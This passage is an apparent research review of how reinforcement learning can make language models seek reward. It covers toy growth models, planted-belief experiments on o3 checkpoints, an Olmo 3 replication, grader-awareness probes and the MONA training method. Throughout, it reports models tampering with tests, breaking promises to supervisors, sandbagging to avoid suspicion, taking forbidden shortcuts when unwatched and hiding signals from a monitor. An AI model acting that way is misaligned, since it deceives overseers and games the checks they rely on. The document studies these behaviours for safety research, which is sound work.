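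The replicator rule also lets rare strategies spread faster than a plain policy gradient does. Under a plain gradient with a single adjustable weight for the choice between the two kinds of attempt, the growth of the log-odds has an extra factor of p(1 − p), where p is the rare strategy's share of attempts, because training provides little information about a strategy the model rarely uses. If the strategy starts at 1% of attempts and succeeds 30% of the time, against 20% for the alternative, it reaches half of attempts in 46 time units under the replicator rule and about 1,080 under the plain gradient. With a starting share of 0.1%, the times are 69 and about 10,100 units. How much a low starting share protects a model therefore depends heavily on details of the update that the replicator rule leaves out.

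### When local skill catches up

The argument so far assumes a constant gap, but an agent that practises a task gets better at it without thinking about reward. If its local skill catches up so that the gap shrinks by about 63% every T units of time, the log-odds rise by at most the initial gap multiplied by T, however long training lasts.

If the initial gap is 0.1 and T is 20, the log-odds rise by 2. A strategy that starts at 1% of attempts ends up at about 7% and stays there, because the gap has closed. If T is 100, the log-odds rise by 10 and the strategy ends up in almost all attempts.

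Now make the rewards ten times sparser, so that the initial gap is 0.01. If local skill also takes ten times as long to catch up, T is 200 or 1,000. The products are still 2 and 10, so the final shares are the same as before and the agent merely takes ten times as long to reach them. For sparsity to make a difference in the end, it has to do one of two things:

- It can slow local skill by more than it shrinks the gap. If local skill takes 1,000 units to catch up when 200 would have been in proportion, reasoning about reward takes over instead of stopping at 7%.
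- It can widen the relative advantage. If reasoning about reward succeeds 6% of the time against 2%, and T is 200, its share ends up at about 97%.

Either could happen to the account agent. It may need thousands of renewals to learn which habits keep customers, but it already knows something about how companies score agents. But if that knowledge doesn't help it win renewals, there is hardly any gap to begin with.

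*Physics of RL* reaches a similar conclusion for a single environment. Reasoning about reward can win because it has an early advantage that local skill is slow to erase. It can also win without that advantage if it improves much faster. A comment under the post suggests that it might improve faster because thinking explicitly about reward may make a model more likely to try effective strategies. The commenter adds that the opposite is quite plausible, because task-specific motives could make the best strategies for that task easier to notice.

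### More kinds of task

The post's main result is about the variety of training tasks. Suppose training covers N types of task, each with an initial gap of 0.1 and a T of 20. Suppose also that the habit of reasoning about reward transfers between types at half strength, and that local skill doesn't transfer. The log-odds on each type then grow 1 + 0.5(N − 1) times as fast as they would if training covered only that type.

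With one type of task, reasoning about reward stops at 7% of attempts, as before. It reaches 60% with four types and 99.8% with ten. These results are for a starting share of 1%. If the starting share is 0.1%, it takes six types to pass 50%. More variety can therefore make up for a lower starting share.

The full model shows the same pattern. The post calls the smallest number of environments at which reasoning about reward wins the *critical diversity*. Its plot of this number against the starting share is roughly a straight line on logarithmic scales, so each tenfold drop in the starting share multiplies the number of environments needed by about the same factor. The number grows more slowly in the hand calculation, but the plain gradient's penalty on rare strategies would bring the two results closer together.

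In further simulations, the environments differed in difficulty and transfer was stronger between similar ones. The relationship stayed linear in three arrangements of up to 10,000 environments. The author adjusted the distances between environments to bring the arrangements into a similar range, so the slopes are informative but the absolute numbers aren't.

The result depends on a number of assumptions:

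- Every attempt clearly either reasons about reward or doesn't.
- The model can eventually reach perfect success with either approach.
- Practice with one approach doesn't improve the other.
- The effects of transfer from different environments simply add up.
- Training covers all environments at once. (The author also tried progressively harder tasks, and the conclusions seemed to hold.)
- Thinking about reward costs nothing.
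- Reasoning about reward is an advantage on average, and transfers at least as well as local skill.

The result depends mostly on the last assumption. If a strategy helps on average and carries over at least as well as its rivals, we should expect variety to favour it. As with pooled evidence, the strategy needn't be about reward, which the post acknowledges. The model does add a reason not to rely on a low starting share as protection, because enough variety can overcome it.

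The hand calculation also assumes that each new type of task comes with its own additional training. If the total amount of training is fixed instead, each of ten types gets a tenth of the attempts. The habit of reasoning about reward then grows at 55% of its single-task speed, while local skill grows at only 10%. Variety still favours reasoning about reward, but only because it slows local skill more. Very sparse rewards would have to work in much the same way.

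Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), by Teun van der Weij and colleagues, could help researchers test arguments like this one on real models. It introduces *Trait Selection Decomposition*, a formal framework for quantifying the training pressures that make some traits more common during reinforcement learning. Van der Weij and colleagues report that they verified the framework across training pipelines and models. They want measurements to give researchers a common basis for comparing arguments that have so far been mostly qualitative.

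### Following a trait through training

Soubki and colleagues give another quantitative account of how traits spread by deriving the Price equation for language models. Let s be how strongly an output shows some trait, and let ω be the factor by which an update changes that output's probability. An output that becomes 3% more likely has an ω of 1.03. Because probabilities add up to 1, ω averages 1 over the old policy's outputs.

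The average trait level after the update is the old policy's average of ω times the new trait score. Subtracting the old level leaves

change in trait level = Cov(ω, s) + average of (ω × change in s).

The covariance, or *selection* term, is positive when outputs that show the trait become more likely. The remaining *transmission* term measures changes in the trait score of the same output. It is zero for a trait that can be identified from the text alone, such as whether the output contains an apology, because the same text gets the same score whichever version of the model wrote it. It may not be zero for a trait measured inside the network, since training can change how the network represents the trait.

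Let s be 1 if an attempt reasons about reward and 0 if it doesn't, and let p be the share of attempts that do. The covariance is then p(1 − p) times the difference between the average ω of the two kinds of attempt. If attempts that reason about reward make up 1% of the total and become 3% more likely, their share rises from 1% to 1.03%. The formula becomes the replicator rule if we assume that the difference in ω is proportional to the difference in success. The Price equation doesn't need that assumption, and it holds whether a trait causes success or only accompanies it.

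Soubki and colleagues applied the equation to a small language model, Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct, that was learning multiple-choice arithmetic. Each question came with a suggested answer, and the researchers varied how often the suggestions were right. The reward depended only on whether the model's answer was correct. After 100 updates, the researchers changed incorrect suggestions and measured whether the model's answers changed too.

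When suggestions were right 10% or 25% of the time, the model learned to ignore them. When they were right 50% of the time, the model ended up following almost every incorrect suggestion in one run in three, and at 75% and 90%, it did so in two runs in three. A model trained without suggestions learned to answer 99% of the questions correctly. So in some runs the model learned to follow suggestions even though doing the arithmetic would have earned much more reward, particularly in the 50% condition.

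This is evidence about what happens before policies reach equal scores. The model could follow a suggestion immediately but had to learn the arithmetic, so following had an early advantage. The habit may also have been hard to unlearn, because once a model follows every suggestion, all of its answers to a given question get the same reward and give a group-relative method no training signal. Runs with the same settings also ended differently, which suggests that chance early in training can decide the result. The experiment shows that a model can settle on a shortcut instead of a better-scoring skill that takes longer to learn, but it doesn't show a model reasoning about its grader.

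In a second experiment, Soubki and colleagues trained a larger model, Qwen3.5-2B-Base, on grade-school mathematics for 20 updates. The traits they tracked were 15 of the 32,768 features from a *sparse autoencoder*, a tool that breaks a network's internal activity down into simpler features. They trained only the layers after the one they measured, so that the transmission term would be zero. Features that accompanied correct answers at the start generally became stronger, and those that accompanied wrong answers became weaker. Most of this change happened in the first three to five updates, although accuracy continued to improve after that. If reasoning about reward changes in the same way, the first few updates of a run may be the most informative to examine.

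The predicted changes closely matched the observed ones in both experiments, with a correlation of 0.98 for the internal features. The match shows that researchers can estimate the terms of the Price equation accurately from samples. It doesn't test a theory of why some outputs become more likely, because the equation is true by definition for a trait with a fixed score, and calculating ω requires the model from after the update as well as the one from before. Soubki and colleagues say that the equation accounts for changes without forecasting them. *Physics of RL* does make forecasts, but they rest on assumptions that its author considers unrealistic and hasn't tested on real models.

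### Objections, and how to test them

A commenter under *Physics of RL* objected that the model ignores the drawbacks of reasoning. Some training setups penalise long answers, for example. Suppose reasoning about reward incurs a penalty of 0.02 per attempt. If the success rate is 30% with this reasoning and 20% without it, the penalty reduces the gap in reward from 0.1 to 0.08 and raises the time to reach half from 46 to 57 units. If the rates are 3% and 2%, the gap becomes −0.01 and reasoning about reward dies out. A fixed penalty therefore matters most when rewards are rare, which counts against the expectation that sparse rewards favour this reasoning. Researchers could measure the effect by training copies of a model with different length penalties and comparing how often each copy reasons about reward.

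The assumption that the two skills are independent is also doubtful. An agent that thinks about its score still needs to know how to fix a customer's problem, so practice at the task should help both kinds of attempt. The post's author agrees, and notes that if skill spilled over only in this direction, reward-seeking would be more likely, because local skill could no longer close the gap so easily. Spillover from attempts that reason about reward to those that don't would make reward-seeking less likely. For example, the account agent might work out once that its grader checks the renewal date, then confirm the date out of habit. To find out which effect is stronger, researchers could train a model only on attempts that reason about reward, measure how much it improves on attempts that don't, and then repeat the test the other way round.

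Sorting attempts by whether they reason about reward is misleading when a model mentions its grader and then ignores it. If only one in five of the attempts labelled as reasoning about reward act on that reasoning, a real gap of ten percentage points looks like two, and the predicted time to reach half comes out at 230 units instead of 46. Researchers could check the labels by removing the passages about the grader from a model's reasoning and seeing whether its answer changes. Even accurate labels wouldn't settle which motive gets the credit for a rewarded behaviour. Puria (2026), in *Puria's Shortform*, restates the framework in terms of motives and the behaviours they produce, and allows for motives nested inside other motives, which would be more realistic but give researchers more to measure. Puria argues that researchers can't yet tell in advance whether an intervention has shifted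 the credit from one motive to another.

*Physics of RL* proposes a more direct test of the whole model. Researchers would choose environments in which reasoning about reward helps, then train a language model on examples of this reasoning until it uses it fairly often. Without this initial boost, the habit could take an enormous amount of training to appear. They would then run reinforcement learning on each environment separately, check whether the frequency of this reasoning follows the predicted S-shaped curve, and measure how much of each skill carries over to environments not used in training. They would also train on increasingly large sets of environments. If the model is right, reasoning about reward should need a smaller initial boost to take over as the sets grow. If the required boost stays the same, the habit transfers less than the model assumes, and the prediction about variety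 loses its main support.

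## Do trained models act on what they believe is rewarded?

In July 2026, Højmark and colleagues published a way to measure how much a model's behaviour depends on its beliefs about its grader. They applied it to several checkpoints (saved copies) from a training run of o3, an OpenAI reasoning model, and found that later checkpoints followed the grader's supposed preferences more than earlier ones did.

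### Why asking or telling the model fails

The simplest test, asking a model whom it is trying to please, may be unreliable because a model that wants to please its grader may give whatever answer it expects the grader to like. In one of the study's transcripts, a model reasoned that it should choose users because graders would reward that choice.

Telling the model what its grader rewards is a slightly better test. Højmark and colleagues took short Python programming questions and added a note that the grader rewarded one coding style while users, or OpenAI's leadership, preferred the opposite style. They then swapped the two preferences and measured how much the model's style changed. When they had instructed a model to favour one party above all others, the test correctly identified that party. On the same test, an early and a late o3 checkpoint both leaned towards the grader's preference.

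But the test didn't show which checkpoint leaned further toward the grader. When the note was in the user's message, the grader's lead over users rose from 56 percentage points at the early checkpoint to 69 at the late one, while its lead over OpenAI's leadership fell from 50 to 48. When the note was elsewhere in the prompt, the early checkpoint had the larger gaps. Five other prompt-based tests were also inconclusive, with each checkpoint scoring higher on two and the fifth ending in a tie. GPT-5.5, a later OpenAI model, was even less consistent. It favoured the grader over users by 40 points and over leadership by 19, but after the researchers added one line of odd-looking metadata to the prompt, it favoured users over the grader by 5 points and leadership over the grader by 9.

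The likely reason is that a prompt where a grader and a developer want different things looks like a test, so a capable model may respond to what it thinks the tester wants. In one case, the late checkpoint noted that the grader would decide whether it passed, guessed that the real test was whether it would defer to OpenAI, and chose the leadership's style. Such clear cases were rare. More often, the model considered so many theories about the test that nobody could tell which one produced its answer. The late checkpoint was also worse at following instructions in general, which would shrink its gaps regardless of its motives.

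Part of this argument is circular. Højmark and colleagues expected reward-seeking to increase during training, and they count it against the prompt method that it showed no increase. Someone without that expectation could take the same results as a sign that reward-seeking stayed level. The case for their alternative method therefore depends on how well it does in other checks.

### Planting a belief with invented documents

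The alternative is *synthetic document finetuning*, which trains a model further on invented documents that present a false claim as true. The model learns the claim much as it learned everything else from text, and the test prompt doesn't have to mention graders.

The researchers first described a world in which, for example, OpenAI's code grader gives higher scores to programs that use double quotation marks. A language model split this description into facts and expanded them into about 4,600 documents, such as news articles, internal memos and academic papers, totaling about 10 million tokens. The researchers then trained the model under study to predict the text of these documents.

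They used three style choices: single or double quotation marks, a compact list comprehension or an explicit loop, and code that recovers from errors or stops at once. None has a right answer, so a model has little reason of its own to switch. The documents describe only what each party prefers and never show AI models acting on those preferences, because a model could then simply imitate the behaviour it had read about.

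When Højmark and colleagues asked directly, every o3 checkpoint could report what the grader wanted. Getting the models to use this knowledge during tasks was harder. The researchers left out two parts of the standard method for planting facts that keep a fact from coming up too often, but the models still made little use of the planted facts in some of the more complex tasks.

A model might also recognise the documents as fake. Højmark and colleagues scanned about 80,000 outputs for suspicion and found one in which a model wondered whether the information about grading was a red herring. This is reassuring, though a model could have doubts without writing them down. In a discussion of the paper, one of them said that training on fake documents might stop working on more capable models, which have a more coherent picture of the world and are better at examining their own beliefs.

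### Why the test needs two opposed beliefs

If a model learns that its grader likes double quotes and starts using them, it may be trying to please the grader, or it may have inferred that users like them too and be trying to please users. Højmark and colleagues call the second possibility *belief transfer*, and it made their early experiments hard to interpret. For example, a model trained to please OpenAI's leadership switched to list comprehensions after reading that EU law required them, because it inferred that the leadership would want to follow the law. The models changed their style by about the same amount whichever party the documents described, so the changes didn't show whom the models were trying to please.

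The solution was to plant two opposed beliefs at once. One copy of the model learns that the grader wants some feature f and that a rival party wants the opposite. A second copy learns the reverse. If R is the share of a copy's outputs that have feature f, the grader gap is

gap = R(grader wants f, rival wants the opposite) − R(grader wants the opposite, rival wants f).

A positive gap means the model follows the grader more than the rival. The rivals were users, OpenAI's leadership and a fictional EU regulation. The researchers included the regulation as a control because they expected it to matter least to a model writing code.

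In a simplified model, the log-odds that a program has feature f start at a base level b. They go up or down by g depending on whether the grader favors f, and by r depending on whether the rival does. The first copy's log-odds are then b + g − r and the second copy's are b − g + r, so the gap in log-odds is 2(g − r). The base level b, which is the AI's own tendency to include f, cancels out. The gap reflects only the difference between the two influences, so it can grow either because the grader's rises or because the rival's falls.

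Højmark and colleagues report most of their o3 results in log-odds because percentage points understate changes near 0% and 100%. Rises from 50% to 59% and from 90% to 99% are both nine percentage points, but in log-odds the first is 0.36 and the second is 2.4.

### Later o3 checkpoints followed the grader more

The researchers tested four checkpoints from a capability-focused part of o3's training that included no safety training. They trained 36 copies of each checkpoint to cover every pair of parties, each style choice and both directions. They gave the copies 14 kinds of coding task. Ten of these placed a small coding job inside a moral conflict, such as whether to falsify a compliance report, but the researchers scored only the coding style.

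Averaged over the 14 tasks, the grader's lead over each of its three rivals grew between the first and last checkpoints. For each rival, the researchers calculated a probability of 1.000, to three decimal places, that the increase was real. The gaps among the rivals changed comparatively little.

In the simplified model, either the grader's influence grew or the influence of all three rivals fell by similar amounts. The invented EU regulation probably had little influence to lose, so a growing gap between it and the grader suggests that the grader's influence grew.

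On the four tasks where the researchers checked, the models' written reasoning often mentioned what the grader wanted but almost never what anyone else wanted. In one transcript, the late checkpoint recalled that the grader liked single quotes but didn't mention that OpenAI's leadership liked double quotes. Much of the gap may therefore come from models failing to consider what anyone but the grader wants, which is less worrying than considering their developer's wishes and deliberately disobeying them.

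The late checkpoint also mentioned the planted information more often. On the ten tasks with moral conflicts, it did so in about 11% of the outputs with the longest reasoning, compared with about 1% for the early checkpoint. When Højmark and colleagues counted only outputs that recalled the information correctly, the grader gap still very likely increased (with a probability of at least 0.997 against each rival). However, this filter kept at most 1.1% of the early checkpoint's outputs on any of those ten tasks. A model that considers its grader more often is still more of a reward-seeker by their definition, even if it gives the grader no more weight each time.

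The increase was clear on the short Python questions. On a set of longer, agentic programming exercises, the probability of an increase was only between 0.60 and 0.81, depending on the rival. This weaker result matters because these exercises are the closest of the 14 to ordinary agent work. The models may have been less inclined to satisfy the grader on such tasks, or they may have failed to recall the planted beliefs. If recall is already a problem in a programming exercise, the method will need a lot of work before anyone can use it on a task like the account agent's, which lasts 90 days.

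The comparison also can't show whether sparse or late rewards had an effect, because all four checkpoints come from different points in a single training run. Højmark and colleagues suspect that training on outcomes is the main cause of reward-seeking, but they had no comparable run with step-by-step rewards to test this against.

### Honesty that depended on the grader

The choice of quotation marks matters little, so Højmark and colleagues repeated the experiment to test honesty instead. In their main test, the model has to finish a programming task with a tool it isn't yet allowed to use. To get the access rights it needs, it must promise a supervisor never to use that tool. It can then keep its promise and leave the task unfinished, or break it and finish the task.

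One set of documents described a grader that rewards finishing the task at any cost, and an OpenAI leadership that insists on honesty. The other set swapped these priorities. The results come from about 300 attempts per condition.

| Checkpoint | Broke the promise when the grader rewarded completion | Broke the promise when the grader rewarded honesty | Gap in points | Gap in log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
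| Early | 40% | 24% | 16 | 0.7 |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 78 | 4.2 |

The late checkpoint already broke its promise at close to the 87% rate before it read any of the documents. Learning that the grader rewarded completion therefore changed little, perhaps because the model already assumed this. Nearly all of the gap arose because the model became honest once it believed that the grader rewarded honesty, even though the same documents described a leadership that wanted the task finished.

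At the early checkpoint, both sets of documents reduced promise-breaking well below its original rate. The researchers think this is because all the documents discuss honesty and so bring it to mind. That effect would apply to both sets, so it doesn't explain why the gap between them was much larger at the late checkpoint.

In a second test, the model faces bad consequences unless it falsifies reports to a regulator. The gap was again small early and large late. Both tests resemble the situations in the documents, so they don't show how far the effect would extend to other kinds of dishonesty. But in both, the model's honesty depended heavily on a belief about its grader. Developers who saw only the 9% figure might have concluded that the model was fairly trustworthy.

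The test can't show whether the model wanted its grader's approval for its own sake or as a means to something else. A follow-up post, *11 open empirical problems in reward seeking*, asks whether reward-seeking models are harder to align. It suggests that the strongest reason to think so applies to a model that pleases its overseers now to achieve something else later.

### Testing the method on models with known aims

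Because nobody knows in advance whom an o3 checkpoint is trying to please, Højmark and colleagues also trained models to please a known party. They trained one version of OpenAI's open-weight model gpt-oss-120b to please the grader, one to please users and one to please OpenAI's leadership. For each version, they instructed the model to serve the chosen party in situations where the parties disagreed, and kept the attempts in which it did so. They then had the model rewrite its reasoning so that pleasing that party looked like its own aim, and trained it on the result.

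On short Python questions, the method identified the right party in every comparison. For instance, the version meant to please the grader favoured the grader over users by 81 points. Across a wider set of four tasks, the method also identified the right party for the versions meant to please the grader and the leadership, but the version meant to please users slightly favoured the grader on three tasks.

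The researchers attribute this failure to the training of that version, not to the measurement. The original gpt-oss-120b already favoured the grader, and separate checks had shown that the training to please users worked least well. The user version had still moved towards users compared with the original model. This explanation is plausible, but the researchers offered it after seeing the result. It suggests that the change in the gap from one version of a model to another is more reliable than the sign of the gap in any one version.

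A more independent check came from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation that had trained two models to reward-hack. Redwood used reinforcement learning on programming tasks and gave reward for any solution that passed the tests, however the model had produced it. Both models learned to tamper with the tests. Højmark and colleagues measured the grader gap in these models and in the originals, using short Python questions and the choice between comprehensions and loops:

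| Model | Average grader gap before training to hack | Average grader gap after |
|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-120b | 33 points | 86 points |
| Kimi K2.5 | 2 points | 15 points |

The planted documents didn't mention tampering with tests. A model that had learned only a narrow trick would also have little reason to start changing its coding style to suit a grader. As Turner argues, a model can cheat on tests without any interest in reward, but in gpt-oss-120b the cheating came with much greater attention to what the grader would reward.

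This is also the study's clearest evidence about cause, because it compares the same model with and without a known kind of training. That training combined an outcome reward with tests the model could tamper with, and either could have produced the effect. Separating them would require a third model trained with the same outcome reward but secure tests.

The result for Moonshot AI's Kimi K2.5 is much weaker. Against users alone, its gap rose only from 0 to 7 points, and on the promise-breaking task its gaps were small or negative, and very uncertain. The smaller gap fits Redwood's earlier, independent impression that Kimi was slower to learn to seek reward and reasoned about it less openly. The documents may also have suited Kimi less well, because they described OpenAI's grader and leadership, which are less relevant to a Moonshot model.

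The gpt-oss models may be unusually quick to generalise from this sort of training. EleutherAI's *Investigating reward hacking* found that similar training made them significantly better at exploits they hadn't practised, whether or not they were asked to hack.

### A replication that found no effect

On 4 December 2026, vigji reported that the o3 result did not replicate on Olmo 3. According to the Allen Institute for AI's *Olmo 3*, the release includes records that let researchers trace a model back to its training data. It also includes checkpoints from before and after reinforcement learning with automatically checked answers, which makes Olmo 3 a good choice for this test. vigji did the work during a course, ARENA 9.0, and released the code, documents and outputs.

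A null result can rule out only effects large enough for the test to detect. Suppose each copy of a model produces n outputs and uses the feature about half the time. The effect of training is the difference between two gaps, so it combines four rates, and its standard error is √(4 × 0.25/n), or 1/√n. With 300 outputs per copy, this is about 6 percentage points. An effect like o3's on the promise-breaking task, where the gap grew by 62 points, would be unmistakable. An effect like Kimi's 7-point change against users would be only slightly larger than one standard error, and reaching two standard errors would take about 800 outputs per copy. Random differences between finetuned copies would add noise. A study of modest size could therefore rule out a large effect in Olmo but not a small one.

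The null result could also come from the method. Højmark and colleagues changed their documents and training settings many times before they got reliable results, and they warn that a null result on a new model could reflect a poor setup. This makes their method hard to refute. They could check for this problem by training a copy of Olmo to please its grader, as they did with gpt-oss-120b, and testing whether the method detects the difference.

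Another possible explanation is that Olmo had less reinforcement learning, though its training was long enough to affect how it thinks about tests. According to *Tracing eval awareness emergence through training of Olmo 3*, after reinforcement learning Olmo is more likely to mention that it may be under evaluation than it was just before. About three more weeks of this training, which produced Olmo 3.1, roughly doubled the rate of such mentions. But a model can notice a test without trying to please whoever scores it. Repeating the experiment on Olmo 3.1 would be informative because the two versions differ only in those extra weeks.

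Size alone is a less convincing explanation. Olmo 3 has at most 32 billion parameters, and larger models may form clearer concepts of graders and developers, but Kimi K2.5 is far larger than gpt-oss-120b and had much smaller gaps. Olmo may also have trained on fewer kinds of task than o3, which would matter if variety favours general strategies, as *Physics of RL* predicts. Olmo's reinforcement learning also came after two other stages of post-training. The second, which trains the model to prefer some answers to others, made it talk much less about being evaluated, so reinforcement learning may have started with a model that rarely thought about graders.

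These explanations are compatible, and the result doesn't clearly favour any of them. It does weaken the claim that reinforcement learning always produces enough reward-seeking for this method to detect. The evidence that reward-seeking grows over an ordinary training run still comes from o3 alone.

### What models write about their graders

Two days after the Olmo result, Meinke wrote that models are now "pretty convergently" reward-seeking. The planted-belief experiments don't support such a broad claim by themselves, but there is other evidence from more than one company.

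On tests that Højmark and colleagues designed to bring out reward-seeking, the early and late o3 checkpoints reasoned explicitly about a grader in 30% to 32% of transcripts. They acted to satisfy one in 39% to 42%, so they sometimes did this without mentioning a grader in their reasoning. For example, when a user asked for a random odd number but stray metadata in the prompt mentioned a grader that rewarded even numbers, the late checkpoint answered 4. In tests where the checkpoints could run commands, they looked for grading files in roughly a quarter to a third of attempts.

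Schoen and Nitishinskaya, who studied the same training run, use the broader term *metagaming* for reasoning about "feedback or oversight mechanisms outside of the narrative of the scenario" (quoted by Højmark and colleagues). A model that suspects a customer's email is part of a test is metagaming, even if it then answers the email honestly. Schoen and Nitishinskaya found that metagaming increased during o3's capability training. Reasoning about the reward process also increased when they gave further capability training to models that had already been through safety training, according to a passage of theirs that a commenter quotes under *A Toy Environment For Exploring Reasoning About Reward*.

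The commenter noticed that the released version of o3 scored lower than the two checkpoints in that environment, and concluded that safety training had probably taken place between those checkpoints and the release. Safety training may therefore reduce this sort of reasoning, or at least hide it, but the reasoning may return if capability training continues.

Other companies' models have produced similar cases. According to Højmark and colleagues, Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos (its published report on the model's behaviour and risks) describes a model that improperly obtained the answers to a task, then submitted a deliberately worse solution because a perfect score might look suspicious. They also cite METR, an organisation that tests AI models, which found that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol cheated more often than any other public model it had evaluated in the same setup. The Claude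 case is better evidence of reasoning about an overseer than a high rate of cheating is, because the model lowered its own score to avoid suspicion.

### Signs of grader awareness inside the models

Researchers can also look for thoughts about graders that a model never writes down. Højmark and colleagues report that Anthropic ran a monitor on the internal activity of Claude Opus 4.8 during reinforcement learning. In about 5% of sampled episodes, the monitor found signs that the model was aware of a grader, even though neither the prompt nor the model mentioned grading.

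That is higher than the 1% starting share in the earlier calculations, but those calculations are about reasoning that raises the success rate, and awareness of a grader might not change what the model does.

Anthropic studied whether this awareness affects Claude Fable 5's behaviour, using *probes*, simple classifiers that try to detect a particular idea in a model's internal activity. According to Højmark and colleagues, the probes showed that Fable 5 represents easily exploited training tasks differently from those that are hard to exploit. Both this distinction and the model's unwritten reasoning about graders grew during training.

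A reader of the announcement by Højmark and colleagues quotes further details from the system card. The model's awareness of a grader usually looked like a passive belief that someone would grade the work, though in some cases the model seemed to be deliberately trying to satisfy the grader. This awareness was most common in programming tasks where the grader was easy to exploit. Anthropic relied mainly on a tool that describes a model's internal activity in words, and used probes to check the results. It could not find the same awareness with sparse autoencoders, possibly because the idea is too complex for a single feature to capture.

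The researchers then used *steering*, which means strengthening or weakening an idea in a model by changing its internal activity while it runs. When they weakened Fable 5's awareness of a grader, the model's reward fell and some behaviours that graders encourage became less common. This is better evidence than a correlation because it shows that the model's internal representation of a grader helps produce the behaviour.

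However, Anthropic described the changes as "primarily superficial" in the system card. They mostly affected habits of style and presentation that graders happened to like, and Anthropic saw no large increase in misbehaviour when the model thought less about its grader. The effect on the late o3 checkpoint's honesty was much larger, but the two experiments are hard to compare. Steering only weakened Fable 5's awareness that a grader was present, whereas the documents gave o3 a specific belief about what the grader wanted.

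The model's representations of a grader were also less active in ordinary use than in these training tasks. When Anthropic made the tasks look more like ordinary use, some of the model's coding habits changed considerably, but its awareness of a grader fell modestly at most. Something other than grader awareness must therefore partly cause those habits.

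## Which details of training tip the balance?

Reward-seeking grew during o3's capability training, but the same kind of test found no such growth in Olmo 3. Unless the test failed on Olmo 3, how developers train a model must affect how much it seeks reward. An algorithm that searches directly for the highest predicted reward optimises reward by construction. With policy gradients, reward-seeking may depend on when rewards arrive, what the grader is like, what the model learned beforehand and what else its developers reward.

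The evidence on these details is mostly indirect, because nearly all the experiments measure reward hacking or general misbehaviour, and a model can do either without pursuing reward itself.

### Scoring every step

If a supervisor scored each of the account agent's 200 decisions, task habits should form sooner, but the agent would also have many more chances to learn to anticipate the supervisor's judgements.

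There appears to be no published experiment that varies only reward sparsity and measures reward-seeking, so it is unclear which effect is larger. Çağatan and Zhao (2026) come fairly close in *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents*. They trained small language models on simple text-based grid games. In one game, a short route crosses a forbidden tile, and taking it loses the agent points only when a supervisor is present. A hidden score, which training never uses, penalises the shortcut every time.

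Çağatan and Zhao compared GRPO, which gives every move in an episode the same credit, with GiGPO, which also compares different moves from the same position. The agents learned the shortcut under both. This is expected because the shortcut scores better when the supervisor is away, however credit is divided. Finer credit also failed in a game where the visible and hidden scores agree. Agents in that game lost a point for each step, and they kept walking into water, which ended the episode and stopped the losses. They had rarely reached the goal, so there was little success to give credit for.

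This comparison changed how training divides credit and left the rewards themselves alone. It also didn't test what the agents believed about a grader.

### Crediting each step only for itself

Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, tested a more radical change. Ordinary reinforcement learning credits an action with its own reward and with all the later rewards in the episode. Their method, myopic optimisation with non-myopic approval, cuts off the later rewards and adds an overseer's approval:

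ordinary credit for step i = rᵢ + rᵢ₊₁ + … + r_T

MONA credit for step i = rᵢ + Aᵢ

Here rᵢ is the reward at step i, T is the last step, and Aᵢ is the overseer's estimate of how much the action helps the rest of the task. The overseer must estimate this without seeing what the action leads to. The account agent's call to a new administrator would earn credit if the supervisor thought it sensible, and the renewal would not add to that credit.

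In one experiment, a Gemini 1.5 Flash model wrote test cases for a programming problem and then wrote code to pass them. Another language model scored the tests for correctness, but not for how much of the problem they covered. Suppose thorough tests and easy tests both score 0.9, and the code then passes half of the thorough tests but all of the easy ones. Ordinary training adds the two scores, so it favours easy tests, which earn 1.9, over thorough tests, which earn 1.4. MONA rewards the test-writing step only for the tests' own score, so both kinds earn 0.9.

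The real results followed this pattern. Ordinary training produced easy tests and high scores, but the code did badly on a separate set of good tests. The MONA models scored lower in training and did better on the separate tests. (The researchers had prompted the model to act as a bad programmer, so that there was something left to learn, and they think this affected how it explored.)

In a loan experiment, the model had to rewrite each application to remove the applicant's nationality, then decide using only the rewritten text. In the invented data, nationality always predicted the correct decision, while cash flow did so only 70% of the time. A monitor penalised any mention of nationality. With ordinary training, the model learned a subtler cheat, conveying nationality through its tone. For instance, it described identical finances more doubtfully for an English applicant than for a Welsh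 one. The MONA model didn't do this, and it scored about as well as possible without knowing the nationality.

In these experiments, ordinary training and MONA used the same scores, and both scored every step. The models given ordinary training still cheated, so frequent feedback alone was not enough to prevent it. MONA protected against cheating by giving an action no credit for later rewards that it made easier to get.

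MONA also depends on keeping outcomes out of the approval. When Farquhar and colleagues based approval on a frozen model's later decision, the trained model went back to signalling nationality. By the same reasoning, RUDDER and similar methods would be unsafe sources of approval, because they compute their step rewards from final results. MONA doesn't prevent single-step cheats, such as code that looks up the expected answers. It can also reduce performance, because an agent gets no credit for a good plan that its overseer doesn't recognise as good. Farquhar and colleagues think current systems probably don't need MONA.

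MONA mainly changes what a model can gain by seeking reward. Farquhar and colleagues prove that a MONA agent has no incentive to control later states or rewards, but it still has an incentive to control its current approval, for example by misleading the overseer about what an action will do. An account agent trained this way would have little reason to edit the renewal database, but it would still benefit from learning what its supervisor likes.

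### A grader that the model can read about

A model gains little from thinking about its grader if the grader never changes. Suppose one grader counts renewals in half of the account agent's episodes, and another counts five-star ratings in the other half. Pressing for signatures succeeds 30% of the time under the renewal grader and 10% under the ratings grader, and the reverse is true of pressing for ratings. An agent that always uses the same approach succeeds 20% of the time overall, whereas an agent that finds out which grader it has and adapts succeeds 30% of the time. If the company uses only the renewal grader, always pressing for signatures also succeeds 30% of the time, so thinking about the grader adds nothing.

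*Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (2026) deliberately uses this effect. The method labels each episode with a description of its evaluator and varies the evaluator between episodes, so the model has to use the label to predict what will score well. *Early-stage empirical work on “spillway motivations”* describes the hope that developers could later describe an evaluator too expensive to use, such as a person who spends 100,000 hours reviewing an answer, and get work of that standard. The paper's two experiments are small proofs of concept. If the method works, it produces a reward-seeker by Højmark and colleagues' definition, since the model's behaviour depends on what it believes about its evaluator.

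Seeing the grader isn't enough to make a model respond to it. Çağatan and Zhao also gave the shortcut game to four more capable models without training them on it. The models could see whether the supervisor was present, but all four preferred the shortcut either way. GPT-5-mini averaged 28.1 points on the visible score and 13.4 on the hidden one. The models weren't told what the supervisor did, so they had little reason to respond to it, but their high visible scores didn't come from tracking a grader.

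How often the grader disagrees with the instructions probably matters more than how visible the grader is. In the earlier example, where the grader was faulty in 5% of episodes, it took about 1,500 episodes of each strategy to detect the advantage of pleasing the grader over doing what the user intended. At 10% it would take about 390, and at 1% about 36,000. Reducing the fault rate from 5% to 1% could therefore delay the effect more than twentyfold.

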